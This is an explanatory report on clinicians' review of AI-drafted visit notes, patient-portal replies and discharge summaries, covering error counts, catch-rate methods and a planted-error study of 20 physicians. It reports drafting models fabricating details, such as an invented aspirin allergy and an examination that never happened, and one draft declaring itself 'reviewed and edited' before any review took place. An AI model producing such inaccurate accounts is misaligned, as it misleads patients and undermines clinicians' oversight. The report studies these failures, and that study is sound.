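# How well clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted clinical notes and patient messages

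## What clinicians check when an AI drafts notes and messages

Doctors, nurses and other clinicians constantly write visit notes, answers to patients' questions and hospital discharge summaries. Since about 2023, large language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word from the words before it, have drafted a growing share of this writing. The clinician makes any needed corrections, then sends the draft to the patient or signs it into the health record.

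AI models make mistakes when they draft notes and messages, and hospitals rely on clinicians to correct them. To find out whether this works, researchers have to compare the final document with the draft, and the draft with its source record. The source record is whatever the draft should match, which may be the conversation with the patient, a transcript of it, or the patient's chart.

The question also matters to people who study human oversight of AI, in which a person approves a system's output before it takes effect. Laboratory studies in which volunteers miss a machine's errors leave open whether experts would have looked harder. Clinicians are experts working in their own profession, they answer for the result, and they were often present for the events the draft describes. If they still miss errors, less qualified reviewers probably do too, although clinicians also check under a time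 pressure that other reviewers may not share.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025. They found that 73% used an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. AI was also used by 42% for messages between patients and clinics in the health record's online portal, and by 34% for discharge summaries. A year earlier, only 32% of US hospitals had adopted generative AI for any purpose.

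Such a survey counts a hospital as a user even if few of its clinicians have the tool, and surveys of physicians give lower figures. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. These categories overlap, and neither counts ambient scribes separately. The share using AI to draft portal replies rose from 9% to 19%. This use seems to be growing fast from a smaller base. A 2026 survey of health systems in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* found 80% growth in a year. Use was lower in Britain, at least in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* used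 a scribe and another 39% intended to start soon.

These percentages don't give the number of drafts, which can be large even at one institution. A little over a year after the Cleveland Clinic began rolling out its AI scribe, over 4,800 clinicians had used it in more than 3.5 million encounters, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), a joint account by the clinic and the scribe's vendor. If 1% of those notes still contained an error after review (an illustrative rate), that would be 35,000 notes.

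### Replies to portal messages

*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how UW Health in Wisconsin drafts replies to messages that patients send through its portal. Each message is sorted into one of four classes (general questions, test results, medication or paperwork), and each class has its own prompt, or set of instructions for the model. Epic's health record system adds the patient's message, the most recent clinical note and selected chart data such as age, allergies, medicines and laboratory results. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that UW Health used in 2023, then writes a reply. The clinician sees both the patient's question and the draft on screen, and can start from the draft or from a blank page.

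The reply goes out in the clinician's name, and practice differs on whether it is labeled as AI-drafted. UW Health told patients in general terms that AI might help with drafts but did not label individual messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft beside the 59-word reply that the physician sent. As printed, the draft ends with a notice that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message, even though the review had not yet happened.

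The same draft requires two kinds of checking. One sentence tells the patient that no test results are available yet, which a clinician can confirm by opening the results page. Another suggests a possible x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The reviewer has to judge from medical knowledge whether that is good advice, because no chart entry can confirm it.

UW Health's tool worked from the latest note and some selected data, not the whole chart. If a cardiologist had stopped a drug two visits earlier and nobody had updated the medication list, a draft that listed the drug as current would agree with everything the model received and still be wrong.

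Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. At UW Health, physicians used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found low use in live pilots, where clinicians edited nearly every draft they sent. An error in a discarded draft never reaches the patient, but the clinician may not have noticed it and may have discarded the draft for another reason, such as its tone.

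### Notes from an ambient scribe

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes how these tools produce a note. A microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that shows who said what. A language model condenses the transcript into a structured note, sometimes adding information from the chart. The clinician reviews and approves the note before it enters the record. In one comparison of products, drafting the note for a 15-minute visit took about a minute.

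Errors can enter when the system transcribes the visit or when it writes the note. In a test of speech recognition on orthodontic records, one system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Systems also often mishear or drop "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's entire answer to a question about a symptom. The language model then writes the note from the faulty transcript, so a clinician who compares the two will find that they match. The clinician can catch the mistake only by checking the audio or remembering what was said.

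Once signed, the note is the clinician's own statement of what happened. Colleagues rely on it, and other AI tools use it too. UW Health's portal system, for example, includes the most recent note in its prompt. An error the clinician misses can therefore become part of the source record for the next draft, and when the next reviewer checks that draft against the chart, the chart will appear to confirm it.

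### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay and what should happen next, for whoever treats the patient afterward. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the University Medical Centre in Groningen, the Netherlands, that uses GPT-4o to draft the narrative of the hospital course. The model receives the patient's demographic data, main problem, problem list, coded clinical events and clinical notes in date order. It receives laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if someone mentioned them in a note. Its instructions are to favor clinically relevant information and leave out routine detail. In routine use, physicians get the text as an editable draft, must review it, and decide the final wording.

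Drafts for emergency department visits need less source material. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested a system in which the model drafts from the initial record and the prescription list when no specialist was involved. Fixed rules then simplify the drug terms and add standard patient advice, so the reviewer checks both generated and stock text.

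### Memory, chart and transcript

A doctor checking an AI scribe's note may have little to compare it with besides their own memory of the consultation. According to O'Kane and colleagues, products differ in whether they keep the audio and transcript, and automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. The doctor can check older information, such as a drug dose or a past diagnosis, against the chart, but not what the patient said during the visit. So the doctor reads the note and judges whether it matches what they remember. This takes little time and probably works well for the main complaint. It should work less well for the fourth thing the patient mentioned, or at the end of a full clinic, when the doctor can easily mistake a plausible sentence in the draft for something they remember.

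Clinicians can check an AI-drafted portal reply against the chart, which is a lasting written record. If they doubt a sentence, they can look it up, and a researcher can do the same months later. But looking up every statement separately takes time, and clinicians are tempted to skip the ones that seem right. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

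Checking a discharge summary takes more lookups. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* explains that a single clinician often compiles the summary, although a whole team gave the care, and that the facts are scattered across admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and test results. About 80% of the data in health records is free text. No one person remembers the whole stay, and rereading all the notes would use up the time that the draft was meant to save.

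### Kinds of error

An invented consultation shows what can go wrong. A 58-year-old woman comes with her husband for a blood pressure check. She takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, every day, and says she has felt dizzy twice this week on standing up. Her husband says she often forgets her tablets, but she disagrees. Nobody mentions chest pain. Her blood pressure is 152/90. The doctor keeps the dose the same and asks her to return in two weeks. The AI scribe drafts this note: "Takes amlodipine 10 mg daily. Patient reports often forgetting tablets. Denies chest pain. BP 152/90. Continue current dose, review in two weeks."

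| In the consultation | In the draft | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Two dizzy spells on standing | Nothing | Omission |
| No mention of chest pain | "Denies chest pain" | Unsupported addition |
| 5 mg of amlodipine | 10 mg | Wrong value |
| The husband's remark that she forgets tablets | The patient's own report | Statement credited to the wrong person |

The note reads well despite its errors. The wrong dose is the easiest to find, because the medication list should have the right one. To catch the misattributed remark about tablets, the doctor has to remember who said it. "Denies chest pain" is harder still to catch, because doctors ask about chest pain so routinely that this one may believe the question came up. It is an unsupported addition (often called a hallucination), which means it has no basis in the source record, even if it happens to be true. The draft also omits the patient's dizziness,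 which leaves the doctor nothing to look up. O'Kane and colleagues note that finding any omission means recognizing what is absent. This one could matter a good deal, since a colleague who reads only about the high blood pressure might raise the dose of a drug that is already making the patient dizzy.

Notes are meant to leave out irrelevant details such as small talk, so a missing detail is an omission only if it mattered enough to include. Two careful reviewers can disagree about what mattered, which makes omissions harder to count than wrong doses. Studies also categorize errors differently. O'Kane and colleagues use only two categories, hallucinations and omissions, and the 10 mg would presumably count as a hallucination under their definition.

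### Counting what reviewers catch

The catch rate is the percentage of errors in AI drafts that clinicians correct before signing the note or sending the message. The miss rate is the percentage they leave uncorrected. For example, if a hypothetical set of 50 draft notes contains 40 errors and clinicians correct 26, the catch rate is 26/40, or 65%, and the miss rate is 35%. The 14 errors left in the signed notes are called residual errors.

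Now suppose that clinicians signed 10 of the 50 notes unedited. Whether a note was edited is not a reliable sign of whether its errors were caught. Seven of the unedited notes may have been correct as drafted, while the other three contain four errors. The other ten residual errors would then all be in edited notes. For example, a doctor might tidy the phrasing of the amlodipine note but leave the incorrect 10 mg in place.

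Reviewers can also add errors through false alarms, in which a clinician mistakes correct text for an error and changes it wrongly, for example by "correcting" a right dose from a faulty memory. If the drafts contain *E* errors, clinicians catch a fraction *c* of them, and false alarms add *f* new ones, the signed documents contain *E*(1 − *c*) + *f* errors. Five false alarms in the invented set would give 40 × 0.35 + 5 = 19 errors. The catch rate would still be 65%, so it doesn't by itself measure how accurate the signed documents are.

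Measuring how well clinicians catch errors requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained. Researchers can get an exact count by using planted errors, which they add to a draft or deliberately leave in it before giving it to reviewers. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the reviewers have usually never met the patient and cannot check the draft from memory as a treating doctor would. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes in ordinary use.

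Natural errors are those the model made in real work, and researchers find them by comparing drafts with the source record. They reflect real patients and workloads, but the count is only as accurate as the comparison. Corrected errors are easy to find because the clinician's edit shows where they were, but researchers may also miss the errors that the clinician overlooked. If they found all 26 corrected errors in the invented notes but only 6 of the 14 residual ones, they would report a catch rate of 26/32, or 81%, when the true rate was 26/40, or 65%.

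## How many errors the drafts contain

Estimates of how many naturally occurring errors AI drafts contain vary widely. Published hallucination rates for AI-written medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Some of that spread reflects real differences between AI systems, but a good deal of it comes from how researchers count, including what they accept as an error and whether they calculate the rate per sentence or per note.

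### From sentences to notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest of those rates in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations and recruited 50 doctors to check the results. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if they found no support for it in the transcript, and marked an omission wherever a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

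The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages aren't directly comparable because the average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29. On average, each note contained 0.4 hallucinated sentences and left out 3.8 transcript sentences that it should have covered, so omissions made up 90% of the errors. The doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions to be serious, meaning that they could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions still accounted for 286 of the 370 serious errors because there were so many more of them.

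Clinicians sign whole notes, so it helps to convert the sentence rate into a note rate. Suppose that every sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* sentences of a note are free of hallucinations is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0147:

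- a 20-sentence note has a 1 − 0.9853²⁰ = 26% chance of at least one hallucination
- a 50-sentence note has a 1 − 0.9853⁵⁰ = 52% chance

A rate that sounds negligible per sentence can therefore mean an error in every fourth short note and every second long one.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, though. If the software transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, the wrong drug may appear in the history, the medication list and the plan. A poor recording or a confusing conversation can also produce several errors in one note. When errors cluster, the same number of them affects fewer notes. As an extreme example, if hallucinations always came in groups of four, the same sentence rate would put them in about 7% of 20-sentence notes instead of 26%, and each affected note would have four for the clinician to find.

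In the data from Asgari and colleagues, errors clustered by the method used to produce the notes. The team tested 18 methods on 25 notes each. One method, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 54 hallucinations, while another produced nine from the same consultations. The pooled rate of 1.47% averages over good and bad methods, including one that started from a deliberately flawed note, so it isn't the error rate of any product. One of the best prompts produced two serious hallucinations and no serious omissions in 25 notes, but the team had refined its prompts on the same small set of consultations. All the authors also worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

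### Counts from simulated visits

Two studies of commercial AI scribes counted errors per note or per consultation. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) used scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits at MedStar Health in the United States. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the physician's while one of two scribes listened. Each script was read twice for each product, by different residents, which gave 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 of the 44 drafts (70%) had at least one.

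The residents were doing much the same job as a clinician who reviews a draft after a visit, and any error they missed is not among the 127. Researchers can use a count like this to compare products, but it is a poor standard for judging how well clinicians catch errors, because the count itself depends on how well the residents caught them.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, avoided part of this problem by checking each summary against a transcript that a person had validated. They played recordings of eight acted British consultations, about seven minutes long on average, to seven scribes. Every scribe made errors, and the median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one for the best scribe to six for the worst. The median number of errors was five for summaries of a consultation about a rash, which had no certain diagnosis and needed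 more tests, and zero for those of a headache consultation in which the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan.

Four doctors rated the severity of each error on a five-point scale. About 19% of hallucinations and 18% of factual inaccuracies scored at least four, meaning they could delay a diagnosis, affect treatment or cause worse harm. Only 5% of omissions did. As in the sentence-level count, however, omissions were common enough to make up most of the severe errors (60%). One hallucination recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker.

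All these consultations were staged, and Draper and colleagues suspect that real visits, with interruptions and less predictable patients, would produce somewhat more errors. Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of two scribes in working clinics, with 48,349 visits in the groups using them. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that the trial collected reports of errors through a survey and did not audit the notes. Physicians can report only the errors they noticed, so a survey like this can't measure the total number of errors, which is needed to calculate a catch rate.

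### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues made a much larger count in August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Scribe A produced two versions of most notes, in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

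AI models counted the errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked every note against its transcript 12 times. It looked for one particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, on each of the first 11 passes, and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute those findings, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. The panel upheld 618 of the 5,898, about one in ten.

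The 618 findings were in 177 of the 565 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). There were fewer than 618 separate errors, because two passes could report the same mistake. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, the count fell to about 265, but a cruder grouping method gave 352 to 529. The share of notes is more reliable than the error count because duplicate findings don't affect it.

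Some of the failures could have done real harm:

- In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a colleague to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.
- During a telephone call, a clinician remarked that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note contained a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.
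- A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day, half of what the clinician had advised.

The 31.3% figure may be too high for scribes in normal use. None of the products had access to a patient record, and they often invented details when a name was inaudible or nobody stated the patient's sex. One note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to the health record would usually have these details. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. Counting errors that none of the 12 passes proposed would raise the figure, but nobody knows how many there were. Scribe A had failures in 21% of its notes and the other two in 40% and 42%, but these results don't rank the products, because A worked from written transcripts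 while B and C worked from audio.

### The same errors under a looser standard

Each model on the panel had to refute a proposed error if it could defend the note at all or was in doubt. Acceptable defenses included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. To test how much this strict standard affected their result, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again under a lenient instruction. It now had to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence stayed the same.

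Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The lenient instruction changed 902 verdicts, all from refuted to upheld.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
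| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. The "one note in three" figure therefore depends on the reviewer and the threshold it used, and the same drafts could support a figure anywhere from 28% to 97%.

The standard for what counts as an error affects the catch rate just as much. The panel upheld an average of 1.2 findings per note in this sample, and the lenient review upheld 8.9, including all of the panel's. If clinicians corrected an average of one of the panel's findings per note and nothing else, their catch rate would be about 85% by the panel's count and 11% by the lenient review's. Two published catch rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers used similar standards.

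Fox and colleagues cite two studies by scribe companies in which the error rate similarly depended on how errors were counted. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) lowered the flagged rate for one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Some of that difference may be false alarms by the software. But if much of it is errors the clinicians missed, studies that rely on unaided clinicians to count errors will overstate the share that clinicians catch.

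### Whether clinicians accept the count

Two clinicians checked samples of the census without knowing which findings the panel had upheld. A physician who was one of the study's authors judged 20 of 21 upheld findings genuine. A clinician with no other part in the study accepted all 12 upheld findings they checked. These results suggest that false alarms are uncommon among the 618, but the samples were so small that each is statistically compatible with as few as about 76% of upheld findings being genuine.

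The two clinicians also accepted all 13 possible errors in their samples that the panel had rated as highly important and then refuted. The strict standard may discard many real errors, and ordinary clinical judgment may be closer to the lenient standard. Or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error and asked whether it is real. They rejected only one of 46 items, and the researchers hadn't included any deliberately false ones to test for this tendency. Each clinician saw different items, so the study couldn't measure how often they agreed with each other.

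A further check gave the opposite impression. The physician author reviewed ten omissions that the panel had refuted, gave a verdict on eight, and agreed with the panel each time. But for most of them, the physician saw only the relevant part of the note.

Having more clinicians review the drafts might not settle how many errors they contain. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether something in a draft is an error is sometimes a matter of opinion, so a reviewer who leaves it unchanged may have read it and decided it was fine.

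### Why the share of omissions varies so much

Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one MedStar product and 54% for the other. Draper and colleagues found a share of 84%, and two other audits that Fox and colleagues cite found 76% and 86%. In the census, omissions were only 23% of errors.

The strict standard explains part of the gap. To check whether a drug was fabricated, a model only has to look for it in the transcript, but to uphold an omission it has to judge that the missing fact belonged in the note. The panel, which was told to refute whenever it could, upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model classify the reasons behind 40 of the refuted omissions. In 17 cases the missing fact wasn't important enough, in nine that kind of note didn't need it, and in ten it appeared elsewhere in the note. A human auditor who expects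 to find an allergy in the allergy section might well call that last kind an omission.

But strictness can't be the main reason for the gap. Claude Opus 5 upheld nearly four-fifths of the possible errors under the lenient standard, and omissions still made up only 28% of those it upheld. They were only 31% of the possible errors it was given to judge. Most of the gap must therefore come from the earlier search, or from the products and consultations themselves. Only one of the census's 11 targeted passes looked for missing facts, while the others looked for errors such as wrong doses, invented details and misplaced text. An auditor who checks off each clinical detail in a transcript will start with a very different list of possible errors.

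Differences between products also explain some of the variation. The two MedStar scribes differed by 29 percentage points even though the same team classified the errors of both. Results are closer when studies use the same unit. The census found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians at UC Davis who rated 356 of their own AI drafts reported accidental omissions in 18%.

The mix of errors affects the overall catch rate because reviewers may catch some kinds more often than others. For example, if reviewers corrected 60% of wrong or invented statements but only 20% of omissions, they would catch 51% of all errors when omissions made up 23% of the total, but 26% when omissions made up 84%. The reviewers would be equally good in both cases, so a study should report catch rates for each type of error along with the overall figure.

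### Errors in replies to patients

Researchers have done less to count errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, which often include advice that can't be checked against a source record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, all of which used scales to rate qualities such as accuracy, completeness and empathy. An average accuracy score doesn't show how many drafts contain an error. The studies that reported accuracy or completeness also defined these terms differently. Some judged a reply complete if it had the information needed to answer the question, while others expected more than that.

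The studies that reported a share of acceptable drafts got very different results, partly because their questions differed. In one, GPT-4 gave appropriate and complete answers to all 20 simple questions about vein disease but to 75% of 20 complex ones. In another, eye specialists judged between 54% and 90% of GPT-4's replies appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Sixteen of the 23 studies took place outside live clinical systems, so these percentages may not match what clinicians see in their inboxes.

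A study at Ohio State University came closer to counting errors in real messages. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two primary care physicians review 201 replies that GPT-3.5 had drafted through Epic's health record system. The physicians found a problem with the information in 89 drafts (44.3%). Most often, the draft failed to address what the patient wanted to know. For example, one patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information about donating blood. Other drafts wrongly described how the clinic worked.

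The information was wrong in 11 of 139 replies to general messages and in 10 of 62 replies to clerical ones, such as requests for paperwork, medications or test results. The error rate is therefore about 10%, or 44% if accurate replies that miss the point also count as errors. A clinician might fix or discard either kind, but only a wrong statement is likely to mislead the patient if the clinician misses it.

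Neither percentage is a good estimate for the tools that clinics use now. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and in this pilot it had no access to clinic notes. The patients' messages were also chosen for variety, so they don't represent an ordinary inbox. The figure for wrong information includes every draft that even one physician marked as wrong, which would raise it. But the physicians saw only the chart information given to the model and assumed it was accurate, so they would have missed any error that came from an outdated chart.

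## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planting errors gives researchers an exact count of the errors reviewers should catch, but the catch rate they measure depends on which errors they chose, how many drafts contained one, and what the reviewers knew about the test.

### Building the test

The researcher first chooses the errors, each of which needs a clear correct version to show whether a reviewer fixed it. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had medical students put errors into 244 real hospital notes for *MEDEC*, a collection of clinical texts for testing error detection. Every error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This makes an error provable, but it also gives the reviewer at least two clues that a natural error might not offer.

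Omissions are harder to plant than wrong statements because notes often repeat facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that 32% of the 1,791 facts they traced appeared in more than one place in the note. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A test that uses only complete omissions therefore over-represents facts that the note mentioned once.

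Apart from the planted error, the rest of the note also has to be correct. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers often use as answer keys, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, though a looser or stricter standard would change these numbers. If a researcher plants one error in a note that already has seven, a reviewer who corrects only two of the original seven will appear to have missed the only error and raised two false alarms.

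Next, the researcher decides how many drafts will contain an error. A high share gives more data per hour of clinician time. If only 5% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer has to read 80 drafts to see four errors. But a reviewer who finds an error in every second draft will soon start looking for more.

The instructions matter for the same reason. Clinicians who know they are supposed to find errors show what they can catch when they try. To learn what clinicians catch in ordinary work, researchers ask them to answer the messages or sign the notes, and tell them the purpose afterward. Some researchers also give reviewers a reason to trust the system first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right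 for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

The clinicians then edit and send the drafts, and the researcher checks each final text for the planted error. The researcher also needs a rule for scoring partial fixes. If a draft fails to tell a patient to seek emergency care and the physician adds "call us if this gets worse," one scorer might count that as a correction and another as a miss.

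A reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error, so researchers also have to score how reviewers handle correct text. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 language models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. A model that flagged every note would get no pairs right, but on a set with equal numbers of faulty and correct notes it would still score 0.67 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct.

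### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a test of this kind on portal messages, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The team came from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors:

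- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, although they were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the researchers' two categories, objective inaccuracies and potentially harmful omissions. The misspelling and the vaccine advice seem to belong to the first and the two missed emergencies to the second. A physician could apparently find all four from the message, the draft and medical knowledge, without searching a chart.

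Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each of the four planted errors, epocrates reports. The average physician missed about two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only five physicians flagged the missing ketoacidosis warning, and one physician corrected all four drafts. These figures imply about 54 misses in 80 chances, so the other 19 physicians made roughly 22 corrections, or just over one each.

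Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so between four and eight must have edited each draft but left its error in place.

The physicians still liked the drafts. PcMED Project reports that in a survey after the task, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload, and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% agreed that the drafts were accurate, so at least four of the 20 physicians trusted the drafts but did not agree that they were accurate. At least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had just sent a patient an uncorrected error.

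Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, so a physician might reasonably approve of the set as a whole, which makes these ratings less contradictory than they look. But the ratings show that physicians' approval of a drafting tool is poor evidence that they are catching its mistakes. That is a problem for research on AI-drafted replies, because the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed mostly measured ratings, use and time.

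### What a sample of 20 can establish

If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the miss rate in the sample is 65%. The rate among all similar physicians could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion *p* among *n* people is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 13 of 20, it runs from 43% to 82%. For 15 of 20, it runs from 53% to 89%.

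The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the study can't show that the ketoacidosis omission was harder to catch than the misspelled drug name. It also can't show that the two kinds of error were equally hard to catch, because with two errors of each kind and 20 physicians, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Fox and colleagues cite the study as a sign that physicians catch omissions about as often as objective errors, unlike the AI reviewers they tested, which did much worse on omissions.

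Combining all four errors gives 80 decisions instead of 20 and narrows the interval to 57% to 77% (54 misses in 80). But this calculation assumes the decisions are independent, and a physician who skims one draft probably skims the others. If decisions by the same physician have a correlation of *r*, then 80 decisions provide about as much information as 80/(1 + 3*r*) independent ones. If *r* were 0.3, for example, they would be equivalent to about 42 independent decisions, and the interval would widen to about 52% to 80%.

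Even so, the sample is large enough to reject the idea that physicians reliably catch errors like these. If the true miss rate were 10%, 13 misses in 20 would be practically impossible.

The interval accounts for uncertainty about the physicians but not about the errors, of which the study had only four. Recruiting 2,000 physicians would not have solved this problem. If the researchers had replaced one of the errors that 13 physicians missed with an obvious one that every physician caught, the total would have fallen from 54 misses to 41, and the miss rate from about two thirds to about half.

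### Which way the design could push the result

The four planted errors may have been harder to catch than the usual faults in AI-drafted replies. In the Ohio State study of real messages, the most common problem was that drafts missed the patient's point, which most physicians would presumably notice. But the planted errors may also have been easier to catch than some that occur in practice, because none seems to have required searching old notes.

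Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, which probably made them easier to catch than they would be in practice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in a brief on AI and diagnosis that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong. At Ohio State, about 10% of drafts contained wrong information even with an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer such errors. If vigilance falls with the error rate, physicians using a better model would miss a larger share of its errors, though there would be fewer to miss. A session of 18 messages may be too short for vigilance to fall as far as it would among physicians who have approved hundreds of good drafts.

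The test conditions could have pushed the miss rate either way. Because the patients were invented, nobody could come to harm, so physicians had less reason to be careful. They also had no memory of the patient to make a wrong sentence stand out. Both would raise the miss rate. But the participants knew that researchers would look at their work, and they had only 18 messages to answer, which would lower it. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, say that primary care physicians receive almost 50 a day, which they have to fit around appointments.

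The simulation is also weak evidence of how many errors would reach patients, because in practice clinicians discard most AI-drafted replies. If they discard faulty drafts at least as often as good ones, far fewer than two thirds of the errors would reach patients. The miss rate is more informative about drafts that a physician has decided to use.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. All 20 physicians Biro and Ratwani describe received drafts. Physicians who write their own replies also overlook emergencies, so without such a group nobody can tell how much of the miss rate the drafts caused. If 30% (an invented figure) of the physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, the draft would account for 45 of the 75 percentage points. For the misspelled drug name, the miss rate without a draft might be close to zero.

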